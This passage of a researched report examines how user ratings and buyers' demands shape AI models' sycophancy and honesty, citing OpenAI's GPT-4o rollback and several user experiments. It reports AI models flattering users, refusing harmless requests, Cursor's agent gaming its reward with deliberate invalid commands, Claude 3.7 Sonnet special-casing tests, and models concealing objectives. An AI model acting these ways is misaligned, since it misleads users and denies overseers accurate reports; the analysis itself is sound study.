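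Developers sell largely the same general model to everyone, so a change in training for one large group of buyers could spread further than a change to a building or a wheelchair. Separate versions, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov, limit this spread. They protect other customers when one buyer wants fewer refusals, but when a hospital obtains a more cautious tool, other customers' tools may not become any more honest.

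The California result is promising for buyers who want to encourage honesty in AI models. If many governments required the same independent test of how often a model answers falsely or abstains, testing firms would have a reason to develop it, and private buyers could then use the results. The test would have to measure honesty well, since AI developers would probably train for whatever it rewarded. Builders also expected higher rents from certified buildings, and AI developers may need a similar commercial reason to do more than governments require.

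The Michigan finding is much less reassuring about AI tools bought on user ratings. A hospital stood to gain a few dollars per patient, whereas an AI vendor with unhappy users can lose the whole contract. Doctors also have licenses to protect and a professional duty not to prescribe whatever pleases the patient. A model trained on user approval has only the restraints its developer builds into the rest of its training.

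## Developers' own accounts: what they changed for users and customers

Only developers know exactly what they reward in training, so their accounts are the most direct evidence of whether outside demand changes a model. The fullest account concerns OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and is mainly evidence about consumers. Developers have revealed less about what they change for paying organizations, and much of that comes from launch announcements.

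### How user ratings entered GPT-4o's training

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, the company updates a model by fine-tuning it on good example answers and then applying reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with OpenAI's written rules for model behavior, and popular with users. The model's behavior depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how heavily it weights each one.

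The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal scores an honest critique 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while the ratings signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have 30% of the total weight, the critique scores higher overall, 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model toward flattery. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight to user approval would therefore look harmless when tested separately, but would push the model toward flattery when combined. This would fit OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial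 individually.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new version on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their usage patterns. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

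OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. Its tests for hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress and did not directly block a launch. OpenAI therefore had to weigh favorable numbers against the impressions of a few testers, and it relied on the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

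In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with users who tire of flattery, as many did within days, but it would do nothing for users who keep enjoying it, such as a manager who likes being told for a year that his forecasts are excellent.

OpenAI's changes to its release rules address the problem more directly. The company committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when live tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testers more influence and offer some updates to volunteers first.

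### Usage targets and the version OpenAI restored

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They found that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Engineers made many versions of a ChatGPT update, and OpenAI chose a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores to test on some users. Four employees said users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

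The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH validated users with over-the-top language and was too eager to keep conversations going, but OpenAI released it anyway. User approval therefore influenced the update twice, first as a reward in training and then in the choice between finished candidates. Removing only the thumbs-up reward would not have stopped user approval from influencing that choice.

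The rollback also achieved less than OpenAI's statements suggested. The company described the restored version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in math, science and coding. It accepted some flattery to keep those gains, and did not mention this trade-off in either of its own explanations.

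That version stayed in use until GPT-5 replaced it in August. Within days, ChatGPT's users got rid of a model that praised an idea for a "soggy cereal cafe", but this less sycophantic version lasted for months. Complaints seem to work much better against conspicuous sycophancy than against the moderate kind, which is probably more dangerous in an office because it is easier to miss.

OpenAI's spokesperson told the newspaper that the company looks at whether users return to ChatGPT as evidence that it is useful. People do come back to useful tools, but a return rate can't distinguish users who got good advice from users who got bad advice and enjoyed it.

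The newspaper's account deserves some caution because some of the employees spoke anonymously and the paper sued OpenAI over copyright in 2023. But the main facts are well supported, since OpenAI itself lists usage patterns among its live measures and admits that it overruled its testers' doubts.

The ratings came from ChatGPT, and OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default. The problem didn't begin with a hospital or a law firm asking for an agreeable model. Still, a company that gave its staff ChatGPT would probably have received a model shaped by consumers' ratings. And a company that renews a tool because its staff like it is using much the same measure that misled OpenAI.

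### Complaints about coldness and caution

OpenAI made GPT-5 less sycophantic. When it launched the model in August 2025, the company reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on a test designed to provoke them. Many users were unhappy, complaining that GPT-5 was cold and its answers short. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Announces That It’s Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*, reports that Altman announced GPT-4o's return just over 24 hours after the company had said it was retiring its older models.

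OpenAI then made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question". The company said in a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. That is possible, because a model can be warm without being sycophantic, just as a good doctor can deliver bad news kindly. But researchers measure sycophancy in several incompatible ways, so unpublished tests are weak reassurance.

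In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" because of competitive pressure. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and the accompanying goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. By then OpenAI was also letting customers choose among personalities, which lets it offer a friendly model to people who want one without giving it to everyone.

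When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it reported that 0.1% of users still chose it each day. By then only paying users could select it, so the figure understates its appeal, but the users who complained loudest in August 2025 may well have been a small minority. A developer that judges demand by complaints hears mostly from people with strong feelings.

Users also complained about excessive caution. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes a March update that "directly reflects user feedback". The previous model had refused some questions it could have answered safely and lectured users who asked others. When asked to help calculate the path of an arrow over a very long distance, it began by saying what it couldn't help with. The new model agreed immediately and asked about the bow and the target.

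The safety results were mixed. OpenAI disclosed in its safety report that the new model did worse than its predecessor on tests involving disallowed sexual content and self-harm. The company saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm when it reviewed live use, and it relied on additional safeguards in ChatGPT to limit sexual content. Training a model to refuse less often may also make it refuse less when it should. This could explain the worse test results, but several things changed between the two models, so the cause is uncertain.

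OpenAI released this model even though its self-harm results differed between fixed tests and live use. In April 2025, both sets of results had looked good, and the only evidence against the update was testers' impressions. This time the company checked live responses for harm instead of relying on users' approval, and it published the poor results.

### A model tuned for business software

Eleven days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 for companies that build their own software on its models. OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* (2025) that it had worked closely with such companies to optimize the model for the tasks that mattered most to them. This is the clearest statement by a leading AI developer that paying customers' needs influenced a general model's training.

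OpenAI used customers' feedback about which kinds of instruction mattered most to them to build an internal test, with categories such as following a format, performing steps in order and avoiding things the customer had forbidden. Another category, overconfidence, covers whether a model says "I don't know" when information is missing and the customer has told it to say so in that case. Business customers had therefore asked for a form of abstention. GPT-4.1 scored 49% on the hard part of the test, compared with 29% for GPT-4o, but these scores combine all the categories, so they don't show how much abstention improved.

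Customers also ran the model on their own tests. Blue J, which makes tax research software, found GPT-4.1 53% more accurate than GPT-4o on its hardest tax cases. Windsurf, which makes a programming tool, reported a score 60% higher on a benchmark that tracks how often reviewers accept a code change the first time. Both companies rewarded correct work on tasks they understood well. These results are a biased sample, since OpenAI was unlikely to include unfavorable results in its launch announcement.

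Later tests suggest that tuning for business use did not make GPT-4.1 especially safe. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models. Anthropic found GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o more willing than OpenAI's o3 to cooperate with harmful requests from simulated users. It also found that GPT-4.1 and its own Claude Opus 4 were particularly likely to end up validating users with delusional beliefs. Business customers shouldn't be blamed for either result, because GPT-4o was also more willing to cooperate with harmful requests even though OpenAI tuned it largely for chat, and the tendency to validate delusional users also appeared in Claude Opus 4, a rival's model.

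### Fewer needless refusals

Anthropic's Claude 2.1, released in November 2023, made about half as many false statements as its predecessor in the company's tests, partly because it more often declined to answer when unsure. Anthropic promoted this to businesses as a reason to trust the model. But users complained that Claude also turned down harmless requests.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily and said the new ones were significantly less likely to. Anthropic could have trained for this by marking needless refusals as the worse of two answers in the comparisons used to train its preference model. Businesses had an obvious interest in the change, since a customer-service tool that refuses ordinary questions is useless. Consumers had an interest in it too, and Anthropic didn't say in the announcement how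 much either group had influenced it.

Although Claude 3 Opus refused less often than Claude 2.1, it gave about twice as many correct answers to hard factual questions and fewer wrong ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusing less, because Claude 3 was also a much more capable model.

A bank that wants a model to write its phishing exercise isn't asking for one that helps criminals. But reducing refusals for such customers can also make the model comply with more harmful requests. Suppose a developer reduces refusals of harmless requests from 20% to 5%, but refusals of harmful ones also fall from 99% to 97%. Customers notice the improvement immediately, but unless someone tests for it, they don't notice that the model now grants three times as many harmful requests.

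### Training on accepted code

Cursor, which makes a popular programming editor, has described a training objective based directly on its customers' behavior. The editor's Tab feature suggests the next edit, which a programmer can accept by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) explains a simple reward of 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and zero when the model suggests nothing.

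If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by offering nothing unless it estimates the chance of acceptance at more than 25%. This scoring rule uses different units but is otherwise the penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues recommend, with the confidence threshold set at 25%.

After this training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them. The number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), while programmers had fewer bad ones to dismiss. Training on users' approval made the model better at withholding bad suggestions in this case because users could reject them at a glance and each rejection was penalized. But programmers sometimes accept code with a subtle security flaw, and the model is rewarded for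 that too.

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, exploited a more complex reward. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), the company reported that it had initially excluded from training any case in which the agent issued an invalid command. The agent learned to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward penalized only code it had written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases.

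In each case, the agent raised its score without serving the customer better. Cursor could spot the second problem because the number of edits fell sharply. But if an agent learned to describe unfinished work as complete, and customers believed it, the usual measures would probably improve.

Cursor sells an application and trains models of its own, so its customers' clicks can affect training within hours. A city that buys a chatbot through a reseller has far less influence. The drawback is that Cursor learns from whatever its customers do, whether or not their employers would have chosen that behavior as a criterion.

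### Payment for resolved cases

Intercom, a customer-service software company, sells an AI agent called Fin that answers questions from its clients' customers. It has charged clients $0.99 for each case Fin resolves. A case counts as resolved when the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves the conversation without asking for more help. Customers who leave include those who gave up and those who believed a false answer.

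Suppose one version of the agent correctly resolves 600 of 1,000 cases and passes the other 400 to human staff. A second version also gives confident but wrong answers in 200 of those 400 cases, and 100 of the customers who receive them leave satisfied. The vendor earns $99 more from the second version, but those 100 customers of its client are misinformed. Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer of this kind in 2022, when it told a man he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A tribunal later made the airline compensate him.

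Intercom has compared models in live tests by how many cases they resolve, so this measure can influence which developer's model it buys. In 2026 it also introduced its own model for Fin, which lets the same measure influence training directly. There is no public information on whether any version has resolved more cases by misleading customers.

The client has good reasons to prevent this, since misinformed customers come back angry or sue. Intercom promoted its own model as hallucinating less and resolving more cases, presumably because clients care about both. The client could reduce the conflict further with a contract that withholds payment if the same person returns with the same problem within 30 days, and by having staff check a random sample of resolved cases.

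### Customers who ask for accuracy

Some of the demand that reaches developers is for honesty. The GPT-5.3 Instant update that reduced refusals also reduced hallucinations. OpenAI reported 26.8% fewer hallucinations on questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance when the model could search the web, and 19.7% fewer when it couldn't. On a test OpenAI built from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, the reductions were 22.5% with search and 9.6% without.

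These are relative reductions. A fall of 26.8% could take the rate from 10% to 7.3% or from 1% to 0.7%, and a hospital would view those results very differently. The flagged conversations also contain only errors that users noticed, so the test rewards developers for removing false statements that people can catch and may miss plausible invented statistics.

VentureBeat observed that OpenAI emphasized reliability over speed and token savings when presenting the update, and that Google and Anthropic were also advertising greater accuracy. Advertising shows what sellers think buyers want, which is useful evidence because sellers see lost deals and customer complaints that outsiders never do.

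Programmers have also complained about a kind of dishonesty that they could detect. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, sometimes made a program pass its tests by writing code that worked only for those tests, so the program failed when someone used it for anything else. When Anthropic released Claude 4 three months later, it reported that the new models were 65% less likely to take such shortcuts on tasks susceptible to them. Programming is an important market for Anthropic, so making its models more honest in this way also served its commercial interest.

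Developers had tests for sycophancy before customers asked for them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had one in 2022, three years before OpenAI's sycophancy failure. OpenAI began reporting sycophancy results after that failure. In an early measurement of real conversations, it found that sycophancy was 69% lower with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% lower among paying users. OpenAI thus made its product less flattering even for people whose subscriptions it wanted to keep.

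In all these cases the developer chose the test, ran it and decided whether to publish. The tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other's models are more credible in this respect. Nearly all the models tested, from both companies, were sycophantic to some degree, a result that neither company had much commercial reason to publicize.

### Certificates for buyers

Developers can also respond to buyers by getting certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI, published in December 2023. An outside auditor checks that the organization has policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks, examines possible effects on people and corrects problems it finds. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and several cloud companies are also certified.

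The standard sets no maximum hallucination rate and includes no sycophancy test. A developer could find that its model flatters users, record the risk, assign someone to reduce it, and keep its certificate even if the model continued to flatter users.

OpenAI had researchers working on problems related to sycophancy before April 2025, but their work hadn't become part of the release process. A careful audit of how the company handled known risks might have exposed that gap. But a buyer that awards points for a management certificate rewards procedures, and a developer can earn those points without changing how it trains a model.

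### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, is a different kind of account because a company can be sued for misleading investors. On the cover, Anthropic presents its legal structure as consistent with a commitment to safety. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI.

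According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the filing that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to better protect the model's weights from theft. It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth.

The delay is the more valuable disclosure because it describes something the company did rather than something that might happen. It is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts a slower schedule for better security. But customers and investors also want security, since a stolen model could become a competitor's product. A month's delay to make a model more honest would be stronger evidence about the conflict that critics of procurement fear.

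Anthropic may have lost more by refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. Customers may therefore avoid a supplier because of the government's reaction to its safety policy, even if they don't object to the policy.

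Anthropic described a similar political risk in more general terms. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's concern about "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety. But EconoTimes reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September 2026 essay that companies can compete on safety and still succeed commercially. Anthropic's rapid growth is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it, because capable coding models could explain the growth just as well.

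In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth mainly to the practical quality of its models compared with rivals'. He also mentions problems with data retention for its Fable model. If he is right, customers were reacting to capability and possibly privacy, and broader safety concerns had little effect.

Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned may decline. This matters to buyers who rely on a developer's statement that its model is honest, because the developer can sincerely believe the statement and still be wrong.

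### What developers choose to publish

Companies that sell shares have a legal reason to list almost anything that could go wrong, so a warning that safety "may" affect revenue is almost no evidence that it has. Anthropic also wants to attract investors, which gives it a reason to make safety look affordable. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The trade-off between safety and revenue may therefore be larger than the filing suggests.

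Investors also need to know only about harm that could affect them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about risks to everyone else. The harm from mildly flattering advice, which insurers would also struggle to price, doesn't naturally belong in such a document.

Accounts of public failures have a different bias. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after users had spread examples of its flattery across the internet, when silence would have looked bad. Developers have much less reason to explain a mild increase in sycophancy that nobody noticed, so the published cases overrepresent failures that were obvious and quickly corrected, and may make user feedback look like a better safeguard than it is.

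Outsiders can also underestimate how often a developer makes the better choice. A developer that rejects a popular but flattering candidate model before release has no public failure to explain, so it may not tell anyone. Outsiders would then count the GPT-4o failure and miss, say, ten times when the company chose better.

Developers could settle much of this by publishing the scores of the candidates they reject. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI could report how often users returned to HH and to the runner-up, and how often each model praised a bad idea. If the runner-up was almost as popular and much less sycophantic, OpenAI could have released a more honest model with little loss of business. If releasing a more honest model would have meant losing many daily users, the incentive to flatter was much stronger than OpenAI acknowledged in its two explanations.

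## Experiments on users: whether satisfaction rewards agreement over accuracy

A company that pilots two AI tools and keeps the one its staff rate higher will choose the less honest tool if people enjoy agreement more than they mind being misled. OpenAI's users preferred a flattering version of GPT-4o in live tests, but the versions OpenAI compared could have differed in other ways. Experiments make it much easier to tell what caused a difference in ratings, because researchers can instruct one model to be more or less agreeable and randomly assign people to a version. Several teams have run such experiments since 2025, and their results seem at first to conflict.

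### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports the broadest of these experiments. About 1,500 US adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to divide money between savings and shares, how much to give a stranger, and how much tax an imaginary person owed. For each decision, they first indicated which way they were leaning. They then made about a third of the decisions immediately and the rest after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was either a baseline version, designed to resemble consumer products such as ChatGPT, or a version with an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

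The baseline chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points likelier to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it, and about 62% of the arguments it raised were on the participant's side. If people took this advice at face value, those leaning toward a large gift should have given more and those leaning toward a small one should have given less. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this as

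change in the gap = (effect of the chat on people leaning up) − (effect on people leaning down)

where "up" means toward the higher amount. A positive result means that the chatbot drove the two groups apart. In fact, the choices of people leaning up fell by 0.113 standard deviations and those of people leaning down rose by 0.103, so the groups moved 0.22 standard deviations closer together. They were about 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chatbot, so the conversation closed about a fifth of the gap. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow, although the survey had just drawn their attention to sycophancy.

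The likely explanation is that even a slanted chatbot supplies facts and objections that people had missed. On tasks with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations. People may also discount a chatbot's praise, as employers discount reference letters because nearly all are favorable. This would explain why the gap closed more among people who used AI at least weekly.

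But the evidence for these explanations is mostly correlational, and on matters of taste a smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement. If a chatbot nudges everyone toward the same middling gift, the gap between the groups shrinks even if nobody has learned anything. Participants also became more confident in their choices on these tasks, but nobody could check whether that confidence was justified.

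### Ratings of the more agreeable version

The extra instruction made the chatbot much more slanted. It was 59 points more likely to raise a supporting argument than an opposing one. It also mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often on tasks that had one. The two groups of participants ended up about as far apart as they would have been with no chatbot, so the added agreement canceled most of the baseline version's effect.

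Participants rated the more sycophantic version of the chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, on five-point scales with averages of about 3.5. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference wasn't statistically significant by the usual standard. The choice of model mattered more, since participants rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o.

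Conlon and Schwardmann also sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model favored the user's side on average. About three quarters were less slanted than the experiment's baseline chatbot, and none was as slanted as its more sycophantic one. The slant has not trended upward since 2024, which is evidence against the fear that competition for satisfied users is making models steadily more flattering. But this test wouldn't detect a model that gives a balanced first reply and then backs down when the user objects. The trend could also be flat because other pressures are offsetting the effect of competition, such as OpenAI's efforts to reduce sycophancy after its failed update in April 2025.

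Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that developers may already supply about as much validation as users like. This is only partly reassuring, because if they do, a more candid model would get lower ratings, and a buyer who selects by satisfaction would reject it. Their experiment couldn't test whether a more candid model would be rated lower, because it had no version less sycophantic than the baseline.

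### Advice about real conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer reward for agreement. In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as a time they had excluded somebody, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot treated their actions as reasonable and justified. The other had instructions to treat those actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint).

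People who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In two further experiments, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in written dilemmas and each read one reply. Members of an online forum had judged the person in each dilemma to be in the wrong, but participants again preferred the affirming reply.

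Participants often didn't recognize the agreement as bias. According to the preprint, they used words like "objective" and "fair" about as often for the affirming chatbot as for the critical one. A company therefore can't screen out flattery by asking its staff whether a tool seems objective.

The weakness of these experiments is that they compared the approving chatbot with one told to condemn the user, rather than with an honest one. Some people who recalled a real conflict had presumably behaved well, and an honest chatbot would not have condemned them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Their results show that people prefer approval to condemnation, which is a much weaker finding than a preference for flattery over a fair answer.

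### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They built a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging one, which questioned the user's reasoning. In the longest of their five studies, 1,364 people either used no chatbot or had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. The researchers chose personal situations in which uncritical approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

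Throughout the three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and rated their conversations more helpful than users of the other two chatbots. Their feeling of being understood grew over time, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. This casts doubt on OpenAI's hope that measuring long-term satisfaction would correct for flattery. Three weeks may be too short for people to tire of flattery or discover its drawbacks, but many office pilots are not much longer.

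The ratings didn't reflect some of the sycophantic chatbot's harms. Its users ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. In a separate study with a single conversation, users of a sycophantic chatbot also felt less need to talk their problem through with a friend or relative. If the same happens at work, an employee who has already discussed a plan with a flattering tool may not show the plan to a colleague who would have spotted a mistake in it.

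In another of the studies, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance, while the rest preferred a version that didn't simply agree with them. People who chose the sycophantic version were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to mention useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often mentioned objectivity.

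### Some validation, but not ever more

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one OpenAI model. The objective version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, the ordinary version had no special instructions, and the other two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. All four did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 82% of its answers correct, the ordinary one with 60%, the mildly sycophantic one with 45% and the strongly sycophantic one with 9%.

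Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day week, with one of the versions. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the ordinary one. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. Satisfaction therefore seems to rise with agreement until a model is about as agreeable as an ordinary one, and then level off, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's results.

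This has a lopsided effect on a buyer who selects by satisfaction. Suppose 50 employees try each of two tools, and their ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average difference between the tools then has a standard error of

√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2 points

If the true difference is 0.65 points, as it was between the ordinary and objective versions, the buyer would reject the more candid tool in more than 99 of 100 such pilots. If the true difference is 0.07 points, as it was between the baseline and more sycophantic chatbots in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the buyer would still choose the more sycophantic tool in about 36 of 100.

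Candor itself may not have caused the low ratings. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed, and participants found the objective version much less respectful. Participants also rated the versions in debates about opinions, while the researchers measured accuracy on separate factual questions, so participants never had to choose between a pleasant false answer and an unwelcome true one.

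An experiment on programming suggests that a friendlier tone could remove much of the ratings penalty for correcting users. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) planted four errors in each of two machine-learning programs and asked 24 students to fix them. Each student used two chatbots with a similar tone, one that went along with the student's misconceptions and one that corrected them, sometimes after praising the idea. With the agreeable chatbot, students did significantly worse, corrected fewer of their misconceptions and spent more time following bad advice, yet they rated the two chatbots equally for helpfulness and reliability.

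The experiment had only 24 students, so it could have missed a moderate difference in ratings. But if the result holds more widely, a developer can make a model more honest without losing users' approval, as long as the model corrects them politely. Satisfaction scores still wouldn't help buyers identify the more honest tool, so they would choose based on price or speed.

### Why the experiments disagree

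| Study | Subject | What the sycophantic version competed with | Users' ratings of it | Effect of the added agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decisions, mostly for money | Baseline chatbot, already sycophantic | Slightly lower | Choices stayed closer to first leanings |
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Chatbot that condemned the user | Higher | Less willingness to make amends |
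| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Personal advice | Neutral and challenging chatbots | Higher | Less satisfaction with social life |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy debates | Ordinary and objective versions | Higher than objective, same as ordinary | No clear change in how often opinions changed |
| Bo and colleagues | Fixing programs | Friendly chatbot that corrected errors | The same | Worse results |

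Much of the disagreement comes from which chatbots the researchers called sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues checked that their affirming chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, so it corresponds to Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline chatbot, not to their more sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer this ordinary level of agreement to condemnation, which is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people don't want more of it.

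The studies also measured different effects on judgment. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot, so their main result includes everything useful the chatbot contributed. Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots, so they can't tell whether people who talked to neither would have been more willing to apologize. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared two chatbots of their own and, like Cheng and colleagues, found that more agreement left people closer to their original position.

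The subject probably matters too, because a wrong answer about tax costs users money, whereas an honest answer about a quarrel may hurt their self-respect. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, but their moral tasks involved decisions such as sharing money with strangers, rather than defending something the participant had already done.

Data on people's choices between pairs of answers, which developers also use in training, suggest a similar pattern. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three such collections for Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In the collection with the largest overall gap, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. Much of this preference for agreement was appropriate because the user was right. But among votes on Chatbot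 Arena (later LMArena), the gap reached 23 percentage points when users made unjustified claims about morals or relationships. In a collection designed to represent diverse values, however, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims.

Office work includes both kinds of question. An accountant who asks for a tax rate has good reason to want the correct one. A manager who asks whether he handled an employee's complaint fairly is more like the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A single satisfaction score for the tool would combine ratings from both kinds of question.

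### Whether users notice, and whether warnings help

Satisfaction would be a better guide if people noticed flattery and marked it down, and some do. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analyzed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users recognized flattery by its stock phrases, such as calling an ordinary question "beautiful". Others tested for it by asking the same question in two ways, comparing the answer with another model's, or pretending to be somebody else. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup deliberately proposed bad business ideas, and it supported them all.

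Users who noticed flattery often tried to correct it, for example by telling the model to play a critic. But others wanted affirmation, particularly people coping with trauma or isolation, and Noshin and colleagues reasonably argue that developers shouldn't remove flattery everywhere. The posts can't show what share of users notice flattery, because the researchers searched for words related to it, and people who post about a problem have usually noticed it. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, 71% of the students noticed no difference between the two chatbots after using both.

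The startup user's test worked because that person already knew the ideas were bad. A novice can't run such a test, which may be why the students missed the difference. Obvious praise is also easier to notice than an omitted objection, which may be why GPT-4o's milder flattery lasted longer than the April 2025 update.

An employer might try to solve the problem with a warning. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the same sycophantic chatbot. One group saw no label, one saw a label that only identified the chatbot as AI, one saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one saw that warning plus a statement that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

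The label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings reduced trust and willingness to return by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but they didn't reliably make people less convinced that they were right or more willing to make amends. A modest benefit is still possible, because the results are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt, and the researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter.

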